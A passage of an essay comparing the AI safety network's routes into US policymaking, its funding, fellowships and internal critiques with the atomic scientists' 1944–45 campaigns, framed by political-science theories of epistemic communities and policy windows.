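# The AI safety network compared with the atomic scientists, Pugwash and the arms controllers

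## Expert networks, epistemic communities and political openings

Since 1945, scientists and other specialists have tried to restrain dangerous technologies that they or their colleagues helped to build. Physicists from the American atomic bomb project campaigned over who should control nuclear energy. Later, experts met Soviet counterparts in private, advised presidents and staffed a federal arms control agency that opened in 1961 and closed in 1999. AI safety is a newer field of the same kind. Its researchers, funders, organisations and policy staff work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement begun around 2010 that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Since 2023, governments have sometimes acted on this network's advice and sometimes departed from it.

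The nuclear experts went through several such rises and falls, so they are the obvious comparison. Comparing the two requires some terms from political science, where scholars have argued for decades about whether experts change what governments do.

### Haas's definition and causal chain

Political scientists call a certain kind of expert network an "epistemic community", after the Greek word for knowledge. The term dates from the 1960s, but most later scholars have kept to the definition that Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, gave at the head of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. For Haas, an epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers in that domain need. The members can come from different disciplines, and they need not be natural scientists. They share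 four things:

- values, which give them a reason to act together;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problem, from which they work out which policies would lead to which results;
- tests of validity, meaning criteria set inside the group for weighing evidence and deciding what counts as knowledge;
- a policy project, meaning common work on a set of problems, presumably in the conviction that human welfare will gain from it.

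An epistemic community sets its own tests of validity, so outsiders may accept that the experts have standards without being able to apply them. Officials therefore take much of what the experts say on trust. In Haas's account, the community supplies agreed knowledge, but he does not claim that this knowledge is correct.

Haas explains the influence of such communities as a chain of uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. It begins when officials face a problem whose consequences they can only partly estimate, or one where success depends on other states' choices. His examples include strategies for avoiding nuclear destruction and the early warnings about the ozone layer. Officials then need someone to describe how a physical or social process works and what would probably follow from each course of action, not just raw data or guesses about a rival's intentions.

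Experts' descriptions of a problem reflect their own view of the world. Experts may tell officials directly where the national interest lies, or they may pick out the features of the problem from which officials deduce it themselves. They also narrow the choice by judging some options unworkable, though politicians still make the final decision.

The community's influence becomes institutionalised if its members take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, where their view of the problem becomes routine. Haas suggests, based on research into organisations, that an established group of advisers will stay until a later crisis casts doubt on its ability to advise. According to *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program* (1992), the conclusion to the same special issue, these communities keep their influence mainly through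 the institutions they help to create.

### Movements, lobbies and rival experts

Haas distinguishes epistemic communities from other groups that want to change policy by what their members share. Members of a social movement or an interest group share values or interests, but not necessarily an analysis of causes. Members of a profession, such as economists, share methods and much of their theory, but no single political aim. A subgroup of economists with a common programme, such as the Keynesians, could qualify as an epistemic community even though the profession as a whole would not.

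The international management of whaling, one of the cases in the special issue, involved several kinds of group. The cetologists, scientists who study whales, formed the epistemic community. The managers of the whaling industry were a lobby defending an economic interest. The anti-whaling environmentalists were closer to a social movement, held together by conviction. Haas adds a behavioural test. If new findings undermined the causal beliefs of an epistemic community, its members would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. The test is demanding and hard to apply, because experts can usually explain away a contrary finding.

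A rival expert network differs from other opponents because its members also have credentials and claim to speak for the evidence. In South Africa around 2000, President Thabo Mbeki consulted scientists who denied that HIV causes AIDS, although medical researchers overwhelmingly agreed that it does. The political scientist Jeremy Youde applied the term "counter-epistemic community" to this case. When two sets of experts disagree, an official with little training in the subject may choose the one whose views they prefer.

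Expertise alone does not make a group an epistemic community. Mai'a Cross (2015), in *The Limits of Epistemic Communities*, examined the European Defence Agency and the European Union's intelligence analysis centre, both staffed by senior security specialists, and concluded that neither was one. Real networks also combine expertise with campaigning. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues have applied Haas's term to AI safety, yet that network includes funders and campaigners as well as researchers, and the atomic scientists of 1945 ran a public campaign while claiming the authority of physics.

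### Political openings

Experts can hold the same views for twenty years without influencing policy, then gain access to ministers within a month. Haas attributes this largely to shocks. Institutions operate by habit, and officials often don't notice how little they understand until a crisis forces them to seek help. Sometimes the experts cause the shock themselves, when a scientific finding or report reaches the news and alarms both the public and the government.

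The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of political openings in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three streams that run more or less independently. In the first, people come to see some condition as a problem because of a disaster or a worrying statistic. In the second, specialists draft and revise proposals, many of them years before anyone in power asks. The third consists of elections, changes of staff and shifts in public mood. A "policy window" opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to join the three streams. Kingdon called advocates who do this "policy entrepreneurs". They need a proposal ready beforehand because windows are short. A window closes when officials feel that they have dealt with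 the problem, an attempt at action fails, the event that opened it fades from the news or the sympathetic people leave office.

Jeffrey Checkel's 1993 study of Soviet foreign policy applied this idea to a closed political system. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, adopted a doctrine he called "new thinking", which put cooperation with the West ahead of class struggle between states. Checkel traced much of it to Soviet foreign-policy specialists. He argued that their ideas mattered, but that how much at any given time depended on institutions, individual entrepreneurs and how wide the window was open, which in turn depended partly on the country's international situation.

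Checkel later compared the 1980s with the 1960s, when Soviet specialists already held early versions of the same ideas but institutions kept those ideas from the leadership. By 1985, in his account, the crisis in foreign policy was deeper and the entrepreneurs were closer to the leadership. The comparison is useful because the ideas stay roughly constant while access and circumstances vary. But it is debatable whether Soviet foreign policy was in worse trouble in 1985 than in 1968. By the 1980s many Soviet officials had also lost faith in their economic model, which could have changed policy without much help from specialists.

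"Political opening" is the broader term for a period in which a shock, a new government or a divided elite makes officials willing to hear outsiders. It includes cases where only the people in charge have changed and nothing dramatic has happened to the problem itself.

### When expert communities persuade

A political opening gives experts a hearing, but they can still fail to use it. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) sorted the conditions for success into five groups. She drew on other scholars' findings, which Anthony Zito, a political scientist who studied European environmental policy, had already summarised.

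| Condition | Experts are more persuasive when |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | the problem is new, complex or politically prominent, or officials are unhappy with past policy |
| Political opportunity | they can reach all the top decision-makers and can anticipate what other actors will do |
| Phase of policymaking | they shape the terms of the first debate instead of the final decision, and work on technical questions instead of broad political beliefs |
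| Coalition building | they share strong professional norms and status, and their competitors are less united or less sure of their aims |
| Coherence of the policy field | respected numerical data exist, the subject is a natural system instead of a social one, and their goals fit the norms of existing institutions |

Much of this research concerns environmental and economic policy, often in the European Union, so applying it to weapons requires care. Nuclear strategy fits poorly in the bottom row because it depends partly on whether a rival government will believe a threat, which nobody can measure the way physicists measure a warhead's yield.

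According to Cross's summary, Claudio Radaelli found that experts do better when an issue is both uncertain and politically prominent. Haas, however, cites research which found that informal ties between officials of different countries weakened as issues gained prominence and took on the character of high politics. Both findings can hold at different times, because prominence may first bring experts in and then attract ministers, parties and competitors who crowd them out.

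Cross adds her own hypothesis that a cohesive community will be more persuasive than a divided one with equal expertise. Members who know and trust one another can settle differences privately and present a shared position. She also expects governments to consult security experts more when threats suddenly grow, and any one community to face higher barriers when others present conflicting evidence.

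### The difficulty of proving influence

A scholar who starts from a treaty and works back to the people who argued for it will nearly always find some experts among them, but this does not show that the experts caused the treaty. Cross notes that most research on epistemic communities consists of single case studies, and that Zito admits he picked an easy test for the theory. David Toke and Ronald Krebs, two of the critics she discusses, think that scholars have overstated expert influence by assuming that experts have easy access to those in power. *Bureaucratic and Market Sources of Epistemic Authority* (2022) reports a related complaint from international relations scholars that the framework describes cases without explaining them.

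Leaders' own wishes make the problem worse. A president who already wants an agreement will appoint advisers who favour one, and the record will then show experts recommending a policy and a president adopting it. Haas concedes that officials may seek advice to justify a policy they have chosen for political reasons, and may blame the advisers if it goes badly. He also reports that earlier studies found scientists had at best a slight and passing influence on American policymaking. But he argues that experts whom a government hires for political cover sometimes move it towards goals it did not have at the outset.

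Haas argues that researchers should show an epistemic community's influence by comparing countries and organisations where it was active with those where it was not, and by comparing policy before, during and after its period of activity. Within each case, they should identify the members, use their early publications and testimony to establish what they believed, and trace their contact with officials. They should then name the credible alternatives that the experts' influence closed off, and test other explanations for what the government did.

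This method is sound but hard to apply to nuclear weapons. Few states have had them, so there are few countries to compare. Political openings confound comparisons over time, because the election that brings the experts in also changes what the leader wants. Cases in which the experts and the leader initially disagree are more telling. The leader might reverse a position after hearing the experts, or well-placed experts might fail to persuade the leader. The best-known test in this field is Emanuel Adler's study, in the same special issue, of the arms control experts behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty.

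### Disarmament, arms control and the measure of success

Nuclear experts had two different goals, disarmament and arms control, and what counts as success depends on which one they sought. Disarmament means abolishing weapons, either all of them or a whole class. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which obliges its members to destroy their stocks, is a disarmament treaty. Arms controllers accept that the weapons will exist and try to limit their number, type or use to make war less likely. They count the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 as an achievement, although it removed no weapons.

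Arms control and disarmament can conflict. A missile on a submarine is hard to destroy in a surprise attack, so neither side gains much by striking first. An arms controller may therefore welcome such a missile, while a supporter of disarmament objects to another warhead. Arms controllers can likewise consider an arms limitation agreement a success when supporters of disarmament see it as permission to continue the arms race. People who worry about AI similarly disagree about whether to halt the development of more capable systems or let it proceed under conditions.

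Claims that experts "had influence" can refer to any of four levels of influence. At the first and lowest, experts have access, meaning that officials meet them and read their papers. At the second, they put an item on the agenda, so that a government debates a danger it had ignored. At the third, they change a decision, and the government does something it would not otherwise have done. The fourth and highest is a law or institution that lasts after the people who fought for it have gone. Access is easy to document but proves little. A changed decision matters far more, but Haas's critics dispute claims at this level most strongly because they depend on what would have happened without the experts.

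A network may also change policy and then lose its influence. In the trade negotiations of the 1980s, a community of specialists persuaded governments to treat services such as banking as part of trade policy. Cross notes that the community's influence waned once governments had accepted the idea. The policy lasted, but the network lacked staying power in the stricter sense, which means keeping its influence after the opening has closed.

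The same questions therefore apply to the atomic scientists, their successors and the AI safety network. Who were the experts, and what did they want? How did they gain political access, and what made that possible? What did they win, on which of the four levels, and what did they lose?

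## The AI safety network and its routes into policymaking

The AI safety network began outside both universities and government. In 2000 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded a small institute to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI more capable than people at any intellectual task. Its staff came to think such a system might kill everyone, and from 2005 the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked on preventing that. At Oxford the philosopher Nick Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought both groups' ideas to a wide readership.

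Effective altruists took the lead from about 2015. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, single out the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who each led the safety team at OpenAI for a time, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation Open Philanthropy. All three expected AI to improve gradually and thought the safety problem could be solved, so they worked with the companies and ran experiments on real systems. After 2020 Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic, a competitor. Christiano left to found the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. METR, which tests the most capable models, later split off from the center.

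According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), the network's researchers now work on alignment (making a system's aims compatible with human ones), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), evaluation, control and governance. The network also includes funders, career advisers, training programmes and policy staff.

### Ahmed and colleagues on the community's culture

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University made the fullest study of how this community holds together, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which appeared in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. Their question was how social, intellectual and organisational practices build and maintain the community. They answered it with a qualitative description of four "sites", which Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, set out when Ahmed presented the work there:

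- web forums and career advice, through which newcomers meet the ideas and one another;
- forecasting, in which members estimate when advanced AI will arrive and how badly it might go;
- AI safety research papers;
- prize competitions, which offer money for work on the community's questions.

The authors illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and decides to work on AI risk. She ends up building language models at a technology company and reading safety papers from the forums in her spare time. Each of these places leads people to the next, and the authors conclude that several overlapping communities have merged into one. Because its members now work across companies, universities and policy organisations, the authors expect this community to keep shaping debate about AI despite its critics.

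The study explains recruitment and persistence well. It is weaker evidence about influence because it excludes parallel communities by design, and without a comparison it is hard to tell which of these practices are peculiar to AI safety. Academic economists, for example, also have career advice, working papers and prizes. The study also defines an epistemic community more loosely than Haas does, as one with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. This definition omits the two of Haas's four features that AI safety fits worst, shared causal beliefs and a common policy project.

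### The network against Haas's definition

The network passes easily on values. Its members think that preventing a catastrophe from AI matters enormously, and many have chosen their careers accordingly.

They agree much less about causes. The MIRI side holds that alignment is extremely difficult and that AI could advance suddenly, so governments should halt development until someone solves alignment. Others think companies should keep improving language models until the models can do much of the safety research themselves. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 still divides the two camps. Critics within the community say it helped OpenAI accelerate a dangerous technology. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere and that the grant bought some say over safety. As Campos and Schiff point out, evidence can hardly settle such arguments, because the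 event everyone fears has not happened.

The network has its own tests of validity, including forum debate, probability estimates and experiments on models. Its claim to recognised expertise is weaker, and outsiders have disputed it from the start. Only a minority of the people at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had a background in technical AI research. AlgorithmWatch, a European civil-society group, objects to "false precision", meaning the use of mathematical-looking claims to hide ignorance about the future. The network gained much more standing in 2023, when the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio publicly agreed with it about the danger. But many of its opponents have credentials too. Researchers in "AI ethics", who concentrate on harms such as bias and loss of privacy from systems already in use, include computer scientists at leading universities, so an official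 who consults both groups is dealing with rival expert networks.

Members of the network broadly favour testing powerful models and controlling exports of advanced chips, but they split over licensing in 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and several think-tank researchers in the network urged Congress to license developers of advanced AI, while Jack Clark of Anthropic said that licensing looked like "picking winners".

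Haas's behavioural test is also harder to pass because many members work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. These members have a financial interest in the industry they warn about, and their salaries give them reasons to stay in the debate whatever new findings show. Employers can also restrict what staff publish. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer (*The perils of AI safety’s insularity*) that the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its drawbacks. On Haas's strict definition, then, AI safety looks more like a coalition that shares a set of donors and contains one or two epistemic communities.

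### Grants and the FTX collapse

Most routes to officials begin with Open Philanthropy, which is financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Campos and Schiff put its grants in this field at $330 million by 2023. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Transformer, an online publication about AI whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that the organization has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI". The two totals may not cover the same categories of grant.

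Only part of this money went to policy work. Politico reporter Bordelon (2023) listed the main grants, along with some to companies and campaigners, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

| Recipient | Grant | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, then a non-profit | $30 million | 2017 |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University | $55 million, then $42 million | before its 2019 launch; 2021 |
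| Horizon fellowships | nearly $3 million | 2022 |
| Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk | $5.2 million | late 2022 |
| RAND Corporation, a think tank that advises the US government | $5.5 million for AI, $10 million for biosecurity | April and May 2023 |

For a few months in 2022 the network had a second very large donor, Sam Bankman-Fried. He had made a fortune from his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, and committed large sums to effective altruist causes through the FTX Future Fund. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed told Hendrix that this money prompted her study. Some of it paid for computer science professors to do research instead of teaching for a semester, and they regarded it as an ordinary grant without asking about the ideas behind it.

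FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the Future Fund dissolved. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Organisations that had counted on the fund lost their expected income, and journalists began describing effective altruism as the movement that a disgraced financier had made famous. The network recovered quickly, but this owed little to its own resilience. Open Philanthropy's money came from a different fortune, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that same November, which created the political opening of 2023. Ahmed had asked her colleagues what their study would be worth if the community dissolved within a year. By 2024 she thought the community was bigger than ever. Campos and Schiff are more cautious, concluding that a movement with a handful of donors takes on the risks of each of them.

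### Fellowships, think tanks and shared staff

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy helped to create in 2022, selects people who want to work on emerging technology for fellowships in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The host directs the fellow's work and Horizon pays the salary, an arrangement that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows in Congress and federal agencies. When the fellowship ends, the host may offer the fellow a permanent job.

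In October 2023 Bordelon found more than a dozen fellows whose salaries came from Open Philanthropy. Three were in the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators who worked most closely with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, though Young's office said that its fellow specialised in biosecurity and did little on AI. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was preparing a licensing bill. According to the latest count, in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* from the second half of 2025, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others in the Defense and Commerce Departments and the White House. Having fellows with both parties makes this access less dependent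 on election results. Horizon received $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's foundations.

The fellows' effect on policy is harder to establish. One supported export controls while at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the bureau that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks had a Horizon fellow before he introduced the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips, but his office would not tell the Examiner whether the fellow had helped with it. The three senators and Schumer published a roadmap for AI policy in May 2024 that drew headlines for its emphasis on innovation. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) saw signs of the community's influence in the roadmap's section on safeguards. The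 fellowships clearly gave the network access to policymakers, and may have helped put its concerns on the agenda, but none of these cases shows that a fellow changed a decision.

The think tanks provide analysis that officials can use without crediting a movement. RAND is the most important example. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had been CSET's founding director and then handled technology and national security in the Biden White House. He could spend both of Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants as he saw fit. That April a RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, another philanthropic group, and claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. In September he testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks. Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others had underscored his fright.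 The following month Matheny told a RAND meeting that its analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming White House action on AI. If he was right, RAND's work reached the third level of influence, a changed decision, but he was not a neutral source, since he ran RAND and was speaking to its staff.

People also carry ideas between institutions when they change jobs. Christiano went from OpenAI to his own non-profit, then became head of safety at the US government's AI safety institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His wife is a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants and sat on Anthropic's board, while Matheny joined the trust that helps to govern Anthropic. In Haas's account, experts gain lasting influence by taking government posts, but AI safety researchers who take them often keep close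 ties to a donor, a developer or both.

The network has also offered officials something they can use. In *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025), behavioural researchers looking for lessons in AI safety's success credited its structured evaluations, which produce numbers, and its habit of proposing additions to existing rules instead of whole new systems. These match two of Cross's conditions for persuasion: respected numerical data and goals that suit existing institutions.

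Journalism is a less direct route. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that philanthropists pay for fellowships in major newsrooms, and that roughly a fifth of the people on *TIME* magazine's recent lists of influential figures in AI come from AI safety. She worries that readers will mistake a minority view for the consensus.

### How much of the network is still effective altruist

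Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how many people in AI safety identify with effective altruism. Transformer describes the movement as dominating the field, which is fair for funding but is little evidence of what people in the field believe. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that its fellows held a wide range of views on effective altruism and that some were sceptical. Some fellows have published essays against the movement's apocalyptic arguments. Ahmed recalls people in the movement's branded clothing telling her that they liked the community but did not accept all its ideas.

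The share has probably fallen as the field has grown. Applications to MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) finds that the field has widened to include technical governance and the safety of whole systems, partly in response to complaints that its ties to effective altruism made it ideologically uniform. Newcomers who share none of the movement's philosophy may still depend on its donors for their salaries.

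### Politico's charges and the replies

Bordelon's article made these arrangements controversial. The critics in it complained mainly that the public could not see who was paying, and that worry about distant catastrophe would draw attention away from harms already happening. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the story in *Fortune* a few days later and wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence.

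David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that routing the money through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask its origin. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had links to OpenAI and Anthropic and the fellows it funded might help write the rules for both companies. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said the foundation had played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows. He called the idea of a financial motive misguided, and Moskovitz pledged to put any profit from his Anthropic shares into philanthropy.

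"Covertly" is too strong, because Bordelon took many of his facts from Horizon's and Open Philanthropy's own web pages. But the replies were incomplete. Open Philanthropy wrote in August 2022 that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also wrote that it expected no particular worldview. Zwetsloot would not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Alstott had asked the recipients of his licensing plan to keep the plan and his name off the public internet.

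RAND confirmed Alstott's email and explained that Alstott wanted the document kept private because it was unfinished. Its spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said that strict guidelines prevented any funder from influencing its conclusions. CSET also claimed full independence over its research, and the Center for a New American Security, another recipient, said that it took no institutional positions. These assurances may well be true, but they leave part of the complaint unanswered, because a donor who chooses which researchers to support has no need to dictate what they write.

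On crowding out, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued that Congress has so little attention for technology that it might act only once. Hiday answered that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues more generally that a field concerned only with future catastrophes will reduce less harm and let developers talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. But Bordelon did not identify a bill on bias or privacy that failed because of the network. Venkatasubramanian himself had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022, and Campos and Schiff find that AI ethics has been unusually successful at getting its concerns into government documents. Crowding out is a plausible worry about the future, but there was little evidence for it in 2023.

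### Insularity

Some of the most detailed criticism comes from within the field. Transformer's article describes researchers who live, work and socialise together in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and who often share the same few donors. Many publish first on LessWrong, a forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked colleagues outside academia why they avoided the usual conferences and journals. They told him they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or were too busy.

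Studies of published research suggest the same. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed more than 6,000 papers and found that safety and ethics researchers worked mostly within their own groups, with fragile links between the two. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. The study was a small pilot coded by one person, with no ordinary machine-learning papers for comparison, so it shows that outside checking is uncommon in alignment research, but not that it is less common there than in neighbouring fields.

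Insiders have a reasonable defence. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a result, and by then more advanced models are out. Overworked reviewers in computer science increasingly have ChatGPT do their reviews. And for about a decade most academics dismissed AI safety as fringe, so the people who took it seriously relied mainly on each other.

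Their closeness has probably helped them in Washington, as Cross's hypothesis about cohesion predicts. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley and one of the critics Bordelon quoted, complained that effective altruists were "much more coordinated" than the civil rights groups on her side. But it has also lost them allies. Campos and Schiff observe that the network formed coalitions with the companies but largely failed to do so with AI ethics researchers, who have more in common with it than the companies do. Personal grievances have deepened the split. When Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, some ethics researchers asked why he had not protested two years earlier, when Timnit Gebru lost her job there in a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models.

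## The atomic scientists' campaign of 1945–46

The scientists who built the atomic bomb tried twice to influence what governments did with it. Until August 1945 they worked in secret, and the officials who received their advice rejected it or filed it away. After Hiroshima they could speak in public, and by the end of the year they had helped stop a bill that the War Department, the White House and several of their most senior colleagues had supported.

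### Advice through official channels

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and soon visited Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the Manhattan Project was designing the American atomic bomb. Bohr expected the Soviet Union to build a bomb too, and he feared a secret arms race. He wanted the Western allies to tell Stalin about the weapon early and propose that each country open its industry and military preparations to the others in return for a guarantee of common security. He thought scientists who knew one another across borders could make the first unofficial contacts.

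Admirers arranged for Bohr to see Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August. *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024) reports that Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill was so angry that he told his science adviser that Bohr "ought to be confined". Although Bohr had met both leaders in person, they refused to inform the world about the bomb and called for enquiries into his activities when they met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park in September. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), which takes its name from the British code name for the project, records their decision. The Americans who ran the project were less worried. Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, wrote that week in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he and General Leslie Groves, the project's commander, saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet about the more secret matters.

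The next attempt came from the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, whose scientists had produced the first controlled chain reaction in 1942. By 1945 they had solved most of their technical problems and, according to CERN Courier, began to discuss the post-war world while work elsewhere was more intense. Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, allowed the physicist James Franck to form a committee on the bomb's political and social effects. Franck, a German refugee, had served in the unit that first used chlorine gas in the First World War and later regretted it. The committee's seven members included Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who had conceived the chain reaction, and the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted its report.

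The committee finished on June 11. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) began by arguing that the United States could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years. Foreign physicists already knew the basic science, and the Soviet Union was likely to have uranium because it covered a fifth of the world's land. Having more bombs than a rival would not make the country safe, because nuclear weapons favour the attacker so heavily that the weaker side might strike first. The only good protection was an international agreement. Every country had reason to want one, so the obstacle would be mistrust, and a surprise attack on Japan would create a great deal of it. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island before any attack on Japan.

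The Franck Report made a separate argument for readers who thought an international agreement was hopeless. Without one, the arms race would begin immediately after the first explosion, so the United States should delay the explosion and use the time to lengthen its lead. The report suggested that other nations might overcome the American head start in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

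Secretary of War Henry Stimson already had scientific advisers on a panel of his Interim Committee, which considered what to do with the bomb. They were Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. On June 16 Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, told Stimson that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They reported that other scientists disagreed, and said they had no special competence in political or military questions. They also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it. The Interim Committee accepted the military advice but weakened the diplomatic recommendation. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, it decided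 that President Truman should mention at the Potsdam conference that the United States was preparing to use a new kind of weapon.

Szilard had been trying to bypass official channels since the spring, when he took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Byrnes refused to show it to Truman. In July Szilard circulated a petition at the Chicago laboratory. His first draft opposed any use of the bomb. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), asked Truman not to use it unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 69 others signed. People at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, signed other versions until the military stopped them from circulating. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to collect signatures.

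Groves insisted that the petition go through the chain of command. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces its route from Szilard to Compton, Colonel Kenneth Nichols and finally Groves, who did not forward it until August. Stimson's assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Groves had meanwhile asked Churchill's science adviser about a meeting with Szilard, in a letter published as *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* (1945).

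Compton also had the Chicago staff polled that month. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted 150 votes on five options.

| Option | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then offer a chance to surrender before full use | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then offer the same chance | 26% |
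| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 11% |
| Keep the bomb secret and do not use it in this war | 2% |

According to Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition*, someone manipulated the results to suggest that 87% favoured some military use. The first three options do add up to 87%, but the third began with a test on American soil that would have harmed nobody. Still, only 13% chose an option that ruled out military use, so Szilard's original position had little support even in his own laboratory.

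Advice sent this way had almost no chance of success. Groves thought it endangered the project, while Compton and Oppenheimer disagreed with much of it. The Espionage Act kept the dissenters from appealing to Congress or the newspapers. Groves had also divided the work so finely that many employees did not know they were building a bomb and so could not object. Officials also did not feel the uncertainty on which Haas's theory depends. Stimson's committee was trying to end a war, and four eminent physicists had told it that they saw no alternative to using the bomb, so it had little reason to want a second opinion.

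### The May–Johnson bill

After Hiroshima, the scientists formed associations at most of the large laboratories, but at the War Department's request they said little in public for two months. They began to speak out when Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the War Department's atomic energy bill on October 3, 1945.

*The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding 2004), a history thesis on the movement, sets out the bill's terms. A part-time commission would oversee a full-time administrator and deputy, and military officers could hold both posts. The commission would have custody of ores, plants, patents and technical information, and full power over any research that involved splitting or transmuting atoms, however small the scale. It could ban the release of anything it wished to keep secret. A breach of the security rules could bring ten years in prison, or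 thirty, by Drueding's account, if the offender meant to harm the United States. Accounts of the fines differ.

Drueding does not regard the bill as an open attempt at a military takeover, since it neither required nor barred military officers in the top posts. The scientists were more suspicious. Those at Chicago expected an army man as administrator and a navy man as his deputy, with part-time commissioners too busy to restrain them. They objected even more that the bill made no allowance for a future international agreement and little provision for peaceful uses. Howard Curtis, a scientist at Oak Ridge, said that a foreign colleague who read it would conclude that the Americans were getting ready to bomb his country.

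The House Military Affairs Committee heard four witnesses, all from the War Department or the leadership of wartime science, and closed its hearings after one day. Szilard brought copies of the bill to Chicago around October 9. Within days scientists at every site were debating it by telegram and telephone. Garisto (2021) points out in *December 1945* that the army had made this possible by gathering researchers from across the country into a few laboratories, where they got to know one another. Some also had political experience from the 1930s, when unemployment led scientists to set up a body close to a trade union.

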